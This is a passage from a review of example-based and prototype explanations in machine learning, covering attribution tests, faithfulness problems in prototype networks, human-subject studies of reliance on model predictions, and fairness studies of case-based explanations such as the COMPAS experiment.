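| Straight-line distance, raw features | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

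For comparison, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both class tests, notes that a random choice among ten equally common classes would pass 10% of the time.

Measuring distance in the last layer makes contradictions rarer, but about one in eight of the nearest records still had a different class from the prediction. On the subclass test, the last layer did no better than the raw features. This may be because a network trained only to separate two groups doesn't need to represent cats and lorries differently in its final layer. If so, a lorry could faithfully show what the network represents as similar to a cat, even though it would make a baffling explanation. However, Hanawa and colleagues checked that their models captured the subclasses, and they present the two class tests as tests of plausibility. Only the randomisation test concerns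 faithfulness.

The best measure compares the gradients of two records by direction and ignores their length, so it avoids the outliers that influence functions tend to return. Its near-perfect score on the class test doesn't show that the model relied on the records it selects, because the measure is partly calculated from their labels. In logistic regression, it equals the cosine similarity of the two inputs multiplied by that of the two errors, where an error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, a record of the first class might have an error of (−0.1, 0.1) or (−0.3, 0.3), and a record of the second (0.2, −0.2). Errors for the same class always have a similarity of 1 and errors for different classes −1, so the measure favours records with the right label.

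Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure because it was the only one to do well on all three tests. But the randomisation test is easy to pass. Even a program that chose records at random, using the network's parameters only as the seed, would pass it. The class tests can also underrate influence functions, since the record that most influenced a prediction may belong to another class.

### Patches that only the network finds similar

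A prototype network adds up similarities that it computes in latent space. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can interpret these similarities only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when people do. They tested both directions of this condition with ProtoPNets trained on photographs of 200 bird species.

In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs in which a network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to a bird's head. They then altered the pixels, by at most 8 on a scale of 255, to move the match elsewhere. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had for the head before. People could not see the difference, and the network still named the right species. The researchers then tried to move the match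 of any one of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded in 99.5% of them with one network and 93% with another.

These explanations were still faithful in a narrow sense, because the network had computed a high similarity for the stomach. But the experiment shows that a high similarity may not mean what people think it means. Ordinary photographs, however, don't contain noise designed to move a prototype.

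The second experiment is harder to dismiss. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of half the species, chosen at random, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The compression leaves traces that people hardly notice. Three networks trained on this mixture classified 80% to 82% of new photographs correctly when those of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. The networks had evidently learned to recognise some species partly by the traces of compression, but their explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

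Each problem has a partial repair. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but the networks' accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. For the second problem, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed images at random during training, regardless of species. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the partly compressed photographs and 76% to 78% on the originals. The similarities also became steadier, though not completely steady. This repair sacrifices much less accuracy, but a developer has to know which irrelevant clue to vary, and might not think of traces that different hospitals' scanners could leave in images.

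Someone could also exploit these weaknesses on purpose. *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies prototype networks from an attacker's point of view. In the compression experiment, the networks relied on a hidden clue while their explanations looked normal. A dishonest supplier might try to build such a network deliberately.

### Does the rectangle show what the network used?

ProtoPNet draws its rectangle on a photograph by treating each cell in its 7 by 7 grid as though it contained information about only one square of the picture. But a cell can depend on pixels far outside its square, or even on the whole photograph, because each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the area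 each cell depends on but never uses it.

One study tested the displays of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. A program ranked the pixels by their supposed importance to a prototype's similarity, then deleted the top ones, up to 2% of the image. If the ranking was faithful, this should have made the similarity drop sharply. Two other ways of ranking pixels proved more faithful than the original displays. One, called Smoothgrads, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages how strongly the similarity responds to each pixel. The other, Prototype Relevance Propagation, works back through the model's layers to divide the similarity among the pixels.

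An inaccurate rectangle can make a sound network look biased. In one ProtoTree example, the original display seemed to show the network comparing only tree branches, but the comparison also depended on the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the displays with outlines of the birds and found that much of the apparent reliance on the background disappeared with the more faithful methods. They also cite earlier work in which the imprecise display hid a real bias.

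This affects anyone who edits a network by removing unwanted prototypes, as Proto-RSet allows. A user who removes a prototype because its rectangle shows a green leaf may be removing one that responds partly to the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues warn that ProtoPool and several other successors to ProtoPNet may have the same fault, since they share code with it. The researchers' repair changes only the display, so it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

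In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) left the rectangle unchanged and instead altered the pixels outside it to lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible. If the rectangle contained everything that affected the similarity, these changes would have no effect.

One of their measures is how far the rectangle moves. It equals 1 minus the fraction of the total area covered by the old and new rectangles that they share. If a rectangle of 60 by 60 pixels moves 30 pixels to the side, the shared area is 1,800 and the total is 5,400, so the measure is 0.67. Another measure is the proportion by which the similarity falls. In one of their examples it fell by 75%. If the clay-coloured head's similarity of 3.93 fell that much, the clay-coloured sparrow's total would drop from 5.72 to 2.77. The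 Brewer's sparrow would then win with 5.00, even though the pixels that the explanation highlighted had not changed.

Sacha and colleagues try to fix this by changing the training. The network sees each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's active region covered, and is penalized if the prototype's similarities differ between the two. It also trains on photographs with random rectangles greyed out or filled with noise. They report that these methods reduced misalignment in existing prototype networks. Because their test searches for the most damaging changes, a bad result doesn't mean that the rectangle marking a prototype's active region misleads people about an ordinary photograph. The deletion test of Xu-Darme and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether it does.

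### Removing prototypes from the calculation

If an explanation names the prototypes that mattered, then taking them out of the calculation should change the result. Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, ran this test on PCMNet, their own network, which learns parts of any shape instead of fixed patches. They compared it with ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and an ordinary network. The table shows how many percentage points the result dropped for photographs of birds, depending on how they chose what to remove. (They describe the drop as one of confidence in one place and accuracy in another.)

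| Network | Most similar removed | Five most similar removed | Largest contribution removed | Five largest contributions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.35 | 1.12 | 2.43 | 5.73 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.15 | 51.96 | 9.36 | 75.50 |
| PIP-Net (more accurate version) | 0.01 | 54.14 | 5.13 | 92.83 |
| PCMNet | 41.82 | 75.24 | 55.13 | 89.88 |

In ProtoPNet, removing the closest match changed the result by only about one point, compared with nine for removing the prototype with the largest contribution (similarity times weight). An explanation that lists the closest match first may therefore start with a prototype that hardly affected the result.

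A larger drop may only show that the decision depends on fewer things, though Alehdaghi and colleagues treat it as a sign of greater faithfulness. If a network spreads its evidence over 50 prototypes, removing one will change little, even if the explanation lists all 50 contributions exactly. Their own results fit this reading, since removing the most important concept caused a drop of 71 points when PCMNet used four parts and 53 when it used nine. PCMNet also adds features from outside its parts to the final score, so a list of those parts would not account for the whole decision.

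Alehdaghi and colleagues also covered 10%, 20% or 30% of each photograph around the strongest concept. PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than that of the other networks, which the researchers count in its favour because other parts could make up for the hidden one. That may be a real advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the first test, where they counted a big drop after removing a concept as success.

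Elhadri and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on how to evaluate explanations from these models. They also report that training the same kind of network again can produce different prototypes, because training involves chance. A good test result therefore applies only to the network tested.

### How many prototypes settle a prediction?

People usually see only a few of a network's prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether those few are enough to determine the prediction. In their example, a network uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

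| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The model predicts royal penguin, with a score of 115 against 47 for emperor penguin. If the explanation shows only the strongest match, the user learns that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Another photograph might have similarities of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes and the same values as before for the rest. The royal beak would still be the strongest match, at 8, so the explanation would be identical, but the model would predict emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

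An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the prediction, so the network must give the same class to every image for which those facts hold. The simplest way to find one is to list prototypes in order of similarity to the image, starting with the most similar. Listed prototypes keep their actual similarities, while unlisted ones can take any value between zero and the lowest listed similarity. After each addition, the program gives the unlisted prototypes the values least favorable to the predicted class. It stops when that class wins even with these values.

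With only the royal beak on the list, the other similarities could be as high as 8, and the emperor penguin could win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, limits the remaining similarities to 3. Even in the worst case, the royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81, so two prototypes are enough. The explanation needs the neck patch, but because it is evidence for the other species, someone looking only for reasons in favour of the prediction would probably leave it out.

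Real networks need far longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The last two columns show the average number of prototypes needed for a guarantee.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
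| Cats and dogs | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Mixed objects, 100 classes | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that nearly all the original explanations from these networks are misleading. Their guarantee covers every combination of similarities within the limits, including many that no real photograph would produce. For example, a bird can hardly match every prototype of a rival species while matching none of the unlisted prototypes of its own. The figures are therefore better read as upper limits on how many prototypes a user would have to see. They still show that a display of ten prototypes can leave out evidence that might have changed the answer.

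Their other methods use the geometry of latent space to limit the possibilities further. If a patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. A single distance can therefore rule out close matches with many prototypes. Each explanation is a list of pairs of one patch and one prototype. For correct predictions about birds, this approach required an average of 671 pairs. The simpler method would require 10,632 if each prototype on its list counted once for each of the 49 patches. For wrong predictions about birds, the geometric method had to list all 98,000 possible pairs.

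The repair provides the promised guarantee, but Soria and colleagues accept that people can hardly read explanations this long. They see the length as a finding about prototype networks and suggest that it could help flag uncertain predictions. For cars, the average list was more than ten times as long when the network was wrong as when it was right. The difference was much smaller for birds, and the averages don't show how often a long list would wrongly flag a correct prediction.

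## Do examples help people judge and use a model's predictions?

An explanation's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it is useful. A doctor might catch a misdiagnosis by comparing an X-ray with a similar one that played no part in the model's calculation, yet learn nothing from a list of 200 prototypes that guarantees the model's answer. Testing whether explanations are useful takes experiments with people, and for many years researchers ran very few. In their survey of neural networks paired with case-based programs, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers that adequately tested whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

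Dodge cites this as a finding about 1,102 papers, which makes the shortage look more extreme than it was. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results by title and abstract, looked further into 379, and read 90 in full. Only 34 of those 90 described the kind of system they were looking for. Their search ended in March 2019, and researchers have run many more experiments since. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

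### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 drivers will have an accident, and 80 of its predictions are correct. An underwriter can accept or reverse each prediction. The table compares three invented outcomes.

| | Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76 | 16 | 80 |
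| Examples that persuade | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Examples that expose errors | 72 | 8 | 84 |

Persuasive examples raise the underwriter's agreement with the model from 92 drivers to 100, but the number of right decisions stays at 80. Examples that expose the model's errors lower agreement to 80 drivers and lead to the most right decisions, even though the underwriter now rejects eight correct predictions instead of four.

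Researchers call accepting wrong predictions overreliance and rejecting correct ones under-reliance. A person and a model achieve complementary performance if together they do better than either would alone. In the last row, they would do so if the underwriter would judge fewer than 84 drivers correctly without the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists 13 studies that measured overreliance but only 8 that measured under-reliance. A study that measures only overreliance can't distinguish people who spot the model's errors from people who have become suspicious of all its predictions.

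### What people prefer and what persuades them

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) ran one of the earliest tests, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. Their program predicted blood-alcohol levels, and people rated explanations that cited a similar drinker significantly higher than those that stated a rule.

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to compare several kinds of explanation. People preferred examples for images, audio and sensor readings. For text that a model had classified as positive or negative, they preferred to see the important words highlighted. These preferences don't show that examples helped anyone understand the model better, though Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, describe the study as showing the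 superior performance of examples.

People's preferences also depend on the other explanations on offer and on what they are judging. Binns and colleagues, and later Dodge and colleagues, asked people about the fairness of decisions. In both studies, similar cases did worst among four styles of explanation.

Examples may persuade people to follow wrong advice, which is a bigger problem than people disliking them. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared examples, rules and no explanation in a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. According to the summary that Dodge quotes, both examples and rules seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that neither improved performance because both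 give details of a single decision and leave out the underlying reasons.

An explanation with this effect would hinder an underwriter who has to catch the model's mistakes, even though it might look like a success to an insurer that wants Sarah to accept its decision.

### Learning what a model recognises

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested example-based explanations on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a neural network guesses what people are sketching. When the network failed to recognize a sketch, some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had tried to draw, which showed them what the network expected. Others saw drawings of different objects that resembled their own sketch.

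Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt that they understood the system better, and rated it as more capable. Drawings of other objects didn't always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they revealed its limitations. If so, those drawings may have been more informative despite being less popular, because they could show a user, for example, that the network confuses avocados with pears.

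Obermair and colleagues measured how well people performed with examples rather than how they felt. Participants classified heartbeat recordings as normal or as showing poor blood supply to the heart, and also sorted artificial signals that imitated noisy machine sensors. For each task, they saw four labelled signals, two from each class.

One group saw real recordings chosen from a neural network's latent space. The other two groups saw prototype signals generated by a network. For one of these groups, the network learned the prototypes while learning to classify. For the other, a separate network learned to reproduce both the signals and the original classifier's answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from 73 people, who each classified 30 signals.

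| Participants | Real examples | Prototypes from a separate network | Prototypes learned with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| With machine-learning knowledge | 72.3% | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| Without it | 75.7% | 78.1% | 66.0% |
| All | 73.8% | 79.3% | 67.2% |

The best prototypes beat real examples by 5.5 points, perhaps because they left out the noise that every real recording contains. The worst did 6.6 points worse than real examples, so prototypes have no general advantage. The best prototypes' advantage is also less certain than the number of answers suggests, because only about 24 people saw each kind of explanation, and the researchers calculated their confidence intervals as if each person's 30 answers came from 30 different people. Practice mattered about as much as the explanation, since people who repeated the survey with another method improved by 6.8 points on the heartbeats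 and 5.1 on the artificial signals.

Obermair and colleagues count an answer as correct when the participant gives a signal the same label as the model did. But a participant could score well by learning to recognise an unhealthy heartbeat, without learning where the model goes wrong. The human tests of MMD-critic had the same limitation.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make prototypes for an existing classifier. People answering a questionnaire had to choose the set of prototypes that best matched a photograph. They chose correctly 73% of the time with generated prototypes, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that crop prototypes from real pictures. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't give the number of participants and the questions used only three photographs from the dataset in question.

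### Predicting when a driving agent will fail

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) asked people to predict the failures of an agent that had learned to drive in a racing game by trial and error. The paper's method chooses one real moment from the game as the prototype for each action, such as braking or turning left. A version of the agent then picks its actions by comparing the current scene with these prototypes.

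Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Everyone looked at 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten scenes that came from the ordinary game and failed in the other ten, which had new kinds of road and red obstacles.

The two groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. For the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the prototypes were more aware of the danger, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang don't report a statistical test of this difference.

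The design also makes the result hard to interpret. Because every familiar scene was safe and every strange one ended in failure, people could do well by distrusting anything that didn't look like a prototype, without understanding how the agent chose its actions. That could still be a valuable use of prototypes, since models often fail on unfamiliar inputs. A proper test would need some strange scenes that the agent handles well and some ordinary ones that it doesn't. The mention of millions of simulations may also have made the comparison group more confident than people who knew nothing about the car.

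Participants rated how well each prototype represented its action. For acceleration, they gave similar ratings to prototypes chosen automatically and those chosen by people. For the other actions, they slightly preferred the ones chosen by people.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Examples can make a model's mistakes look more reasonable. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers Using Post-Hoc Explanations-by-Example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three user studies with a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The studies varied the network's error rate from 3% to 60%, and showed some people its nearest training examples. People who saw examples rated the network's mistakes as closer to correct than people who didn't.

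When a model misreads a 6 as a 0, the nearest neighbours of that image may be zeros that look like it. These zeros help a developer trace the mistake, but someone who only has to decide whether to accept the answer may think they support it.

Prototype networks have a similar problem. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Two came from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and the other two highlighted regions of the image. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. On average across the methods, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

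In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still liked having explanations, and said a model without them would have to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate for them to choose it. This preference could lead an organisation to adopt a less accurate model because it offers explanations, even though they do little to help staff find errors.

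The HIVE researchers also asked people to rate how similar the prototypes were to the image regions that the networks had matched to them. Elhadri and colleagues cite the results as evidence of a clear mismatch between human and model judgements. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that someone could create such mismatches by altering a photograph, but the HIVE researchers found them in unaltered images.

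Ford and Keane designed their method of choosing typical examples partly to make errors more obvious. They recruited 98 English speakers online and showed them 36 Kannada digits, half of which the network had misclassified. Each digit came with three training images. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw typical members of the class the network had predicted.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
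|---|---|---|
| Rating of correct classifications (out of 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong classifications (out of 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Predictions judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The improvement in judgement is modest, equal to judging about two more digits correctly out of 36. But people shown typical examples also worked faster, and they became more sceptical of the model's errors but not of its correct answers, as good reliance requires.

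The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether typical examples are better than none. If nearest neighbours make errors look more acceptable, as the earlier result for ordinary digits suggests, typical examples might do better than nearest neighbours only because they mislead people less. But people judging an unfamiliar script without examples would have little information to use, so examples could also prove much better than none.

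The two groups in Ford and Keane's study did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were, so their ratings did not reflect the improvement. Both groups rated explanations of correct predictions as more helpful (over 4.3 out of 5) than explanations of errors (3.3 or less). An organisation that chose explanations by asking users which ones helped might therefore favour those that accompany correct answers, where users need the least help.

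### Making decisions with a model

*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared examples with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. The study tested 320 lay people and 11 experts on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the nearest training images. On the harder task of recognising dog breeds, showing people heatmaps made them and the model together less accurate than the model alone.

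This result is better evidence that heatmaps are weak than that examples are strong. A heatmap over a dog's face doesn't help someone who has never seen the breed, but a photograph of another dog of that breed at least gives them something to compare it with.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people reach their decisions. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from tables of personal data and classifying written biographies. People saw the model's prediction with either a list of feature weights or two similar training examples.

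People made no better decisions with the feature weights than unaided, and the weights increased overreliance. The examples reduced overreliance and helped people and the model together do better than either alone. The quantitative part of the study was exploratory. The participants were also unusual, in that nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them pay more attention than they would at work.

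People's comments help explain the difference. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that people who rejected a prediction already had a strong opinion about the answer, disagreed with the evidence in the explanation, or recognised a kind of case that they expected the model to handle badly. Feature weights describe how the model uses the data, but people can use them to find a mistake only if they already know how the features should count. Examples interfered less with people's own reasoning and gave them new information about the task.

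The examples in this study also included the model's predictions and the true outcomes, so people could see whether the model had been wrong about similar cases and treat an earlier mistake as a warning. Sarah's explanation doesn't allow this, because it includes Claire's accident but not whether the model had predicted it.

Two correct predictions for old customers may still reassure an underwriter too much, because models are usually more accurate on the data they trained on than on new cases. Two cases are also a very small sample. A model that was right 90% of the time would get at least one of two independent cases wrong 19% of the time.

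Chen, Liao and colleagues cite other evidence that conflicts with their result. In an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, also with tabular data, examples did less than feature explanations to encourage appropriate reliance. In other studies they cite, examples helped people detect errors, usually because people noticed that the examples didn't resemble the case in question.

### Experiments with clinicians

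Elhadri and colleagues note that many researchers consider tests with experts on real tasks the best way to evaluate explanations, but rarely run them because of the cost. Two medical studies show that such tests are promising but hard to interpret.

*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several forms of computer support on 302 clinicians from 41 countries. The clinicians chose among seven diagnoses for pictures of skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a model's probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when they instead saw similar images with known diagnoses.

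The clinicians had to work out a diagnosis from several cases when they used the retrieved images, whereas the probabilities gave them the model's conclusion directly. The comparison is fair for a clinic that can fit only one of the two on a small screen, but it doesn't show whether adding similar images to the probabilities would help clinicians decide when to ignore the probabilities. That help could be valuable, because deliberately faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

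*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and some of its patterns are signs of seizures or of a risk of brain injury. The paper's model classifies these patterns by comparing a recording with prototypes, which it shows to the user. With the model's help, eight medical professionals improved their accuracy from 47% to 71%.

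The gain of 24 points is large, but only eight people took part. A bigger problem is that the study compared working with both the predictions and the prototypes to working unaided. The predictions alone might have produced most of the gain, as the model's probabilities did for skin lesions. Measuring what the prototypes added would require another group that saw the same predictions without them.

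### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The EEG study tests a model and its prototypes against no model. The driving study tests prototypes against no explanation, and Ford and Keane test one choice of examples against another. Examples could do well in all three comparisons and still add nothing to a good prediction with a stated level of confidence.

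The type of data seems to matter too, but it can't explain all the results. Several of the encouraging results involve images, where people can compare whole examples at a glance. Wang and Yin's less favourable result and the diabetes study involved decisions about numerical data. Yet examples also helped participants in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study predict incomes from a table. Those participants saw only two examples at a time, and most people have some idea of how education and occupation affect pay.

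A more basic condition may be that the viewer can see when an example doesn't fit. People who can't read Kannada can still see that typical examples of the wrong digit look different. But Sarah and Claire can be alike in every column even if one has an accident and the other doesn't, so an underwriter can't detect a wrong prediction by studying the match more carefully. Much the same is probably true of reoffending and loan defaults, which lie in the future and depend partly on chance.

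Even with images, nearest neighbours can hide a mismatch that typical examples would reveal. This could explain why errors with ordinary digits seemed more acceptable when people saw nearest neighbours, while errors with Kannada digits were easier to spot when they saw typical examples.

Expertise affects whether people can judge how well an old case matches a new one. Keane and Kenny list it as a condition for twin systems to work, since users have to know enough to relate the two cases. Ford and Keane found in an earlier study that people struggled with nearest neighbours when the images were unfamiliar. But knowing about machine learning is different from knowing the subject. In the heartbeat study, people with a background in machine learning did no better with real examples than people without one. They scored 65.6% on the heartbeats, while the others scored 71.3%.

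Experts may also be more willing to disagree with a model. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite research on child-welfare workers which found that less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff tended to investigate further themselves. The skin cancer study suggests this has limits, since bad advice affected its experts too.

People find it harder to reject a prediction when they see only cases that support it. In *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people checked a classifier's answers for fine-grained categories such as bird species. Some saw training images from only the predicted class, while others saw images from several of the most probable classes. Seeing several classes reduced overreliance on the classifier and made people's decisions more accurate.

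Showing examples for rival answers doesn't guarantee that people will choose correctly. In HIVE's task with four possible answers, people saw explanations for all four and still chose the wrong one about 60% of the time. Those explanations highlighted or matched parts of an image, often based on judgments of similarity that people didn't share, whereas whole photographs of four different birds let people compare them in their own way. An underwriter could make a similar comparison by looking at drivers like Sarah who had accidents and drivers like her who didn't, along with the model's earlier prediction for each.

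## Is it fair to judge a person by resemblance to others?

An underwriter looks at Claire's record to decide whether to trust a prediction. Sarah has to pay the higher premium, and she could agree that Claire is very like her and still think the premium is unfair. The main evidence that people see explanations by similar cases as less fair than other kinds comes from the study for which Binns and colleagues wrote Sarah's story, and from a later experiment on reoffending.

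### Joel, Jing and other strangers

Binns and colleagues wrote stories about invented people who had each suffered from an automated decision: a refused loan, a denied promotion, a higher insurance premium, removal from an overbooked flight, or a frozen bank account. Most of the stories included one of four kinds of explanation. Three were the similar case, the list of factors and the counterfactual that the researchers also wrote for Sarah. The fourth was demographic, and gave the share of people in each of the person's groups who had received a particular outcome. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the result.

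In the first study, 19 people in a small British city each read 15 stories and thought aloud. One participant read about Jing, whom the computer had compared with an earlier person called Joel, and objected that Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly, because "there could've been other influencing factors". Another noticed that nobody knew why a past borrower called John had failed to repay his loan, and suggested that he might have become terminally ill. The first objection is that Jing may differ from Joel, while the second implies that John's default may reveal little even about John, let alone anyone who resembles him.

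Some participants didn't mind such predictions. One assumed that the computer had looked at more people than John, and another thought it reasonable to refuse a loan to someone whose own debts showed that he couldn't repay it.

The second study took place online, with 325 people in five groups of 65. Each group saw only one style of explanation, or none, across 12 stories. The researchers left out the airline because almost everyone in the first study had found its decisions very unfair. The style of explanation made no significant difference to the ratings, except for the fairness of the process in the loan stories, where the result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the appropriateness of the factors.

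In the third study, 65 people compared the four styles. They read about someone turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. This time, people consistently rated the process and the factors lower when the explanation used similar cases than when it used counterfactuals, and in the loan stories they also thought the outcome less deserved. Similar cases sometimes scored lower than the other two styles as well.

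Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and concentrate on the details of each story, while people who compare styles directly notice the differences. Sarah would probably receive only one explanation unless she asked several insurers for quotes, so the larger study is closer to her situation. The researchers also acknowledge that the explanations differed in length and format, which may have affected the ratings. The participants were judging decisions about invented strangers, so they had nothing to lose themselves.

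### Twenty-two identical defendants

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a real model. They trained a logistic regression on COMPAS records to predict reoffending from five features: race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of earlier convictions, and whether the person had any juvenile convictions. A program generated all four kinds of explanation for the same defendants. For the similar-case version, it looked for past defendants who were identical on all five features and reported how many of them had the outcome the model predicted. It described the single most similar defendant only when it found no exact match.

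The researchers recruited 160 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw six defendants and one style of explanation. For each defendant, participants made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction and explanation, and rated how fair the software's method was on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants saw a version of the model trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias.

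After accounting for participants' attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race, Dodge and colleagues found that people rated explanations based on similar cases as less fair than those based on factor weights (p = 0.06) or demographic percentages (p = 0.08). Neither result reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and only about 40 people saw each style of explanation. The researchers took this as evidence that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair, and Dodge later cited both experiments to show that people seem to dislike them. The evidence is rather weak for such a broad conclusion.

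One participant commented that it was unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. A group that small can't give a precise rate, and even a precise rate wouldn't show whether this defendant will reoffend. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, or 55%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%. With 2,200 people and the same rate, it would run from about 52% to 57%, but nearly half of the group would still not have reoffended.

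Groups this small were unavoidable. The five features allow 200 combinations, and the training data contained 4,222 people, so the average combination had about 21. Another participant reasonably asked whether anyone is identical "if more things considered". A court could match people on more features, but the groups would shrink. Adding one feature with five levels would cut the average group to about four people.

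In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. A participant could read that a defendant would reoffend, and then that most people identical to him had not. In 24% of cases the share was between 45% and 55%, which the researchers call insufficient justification. (Some cases are counted in both figures.) Logistic regression adds a fixed amount for each feature, estimated from everyone in the data, so its total for an unusual combination of features can differ from what happened to the few people who had it. When that group has only five people, the model may well be the better guide. But a participant who called such a prediction unfair might have been reacting to the mismatch rather than to the idea of comparing people.

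The choice of defendants also put similar cases at a disadvantage. Each participant saw six defendants, two of whom would have received a different prediction if their race alone had been different. Such people made up about 2% of the test cases. They were all very close to the decision boundary, where the model's average confidence was 52%, so the outcomes of identical people were likely to give its predictions little support.

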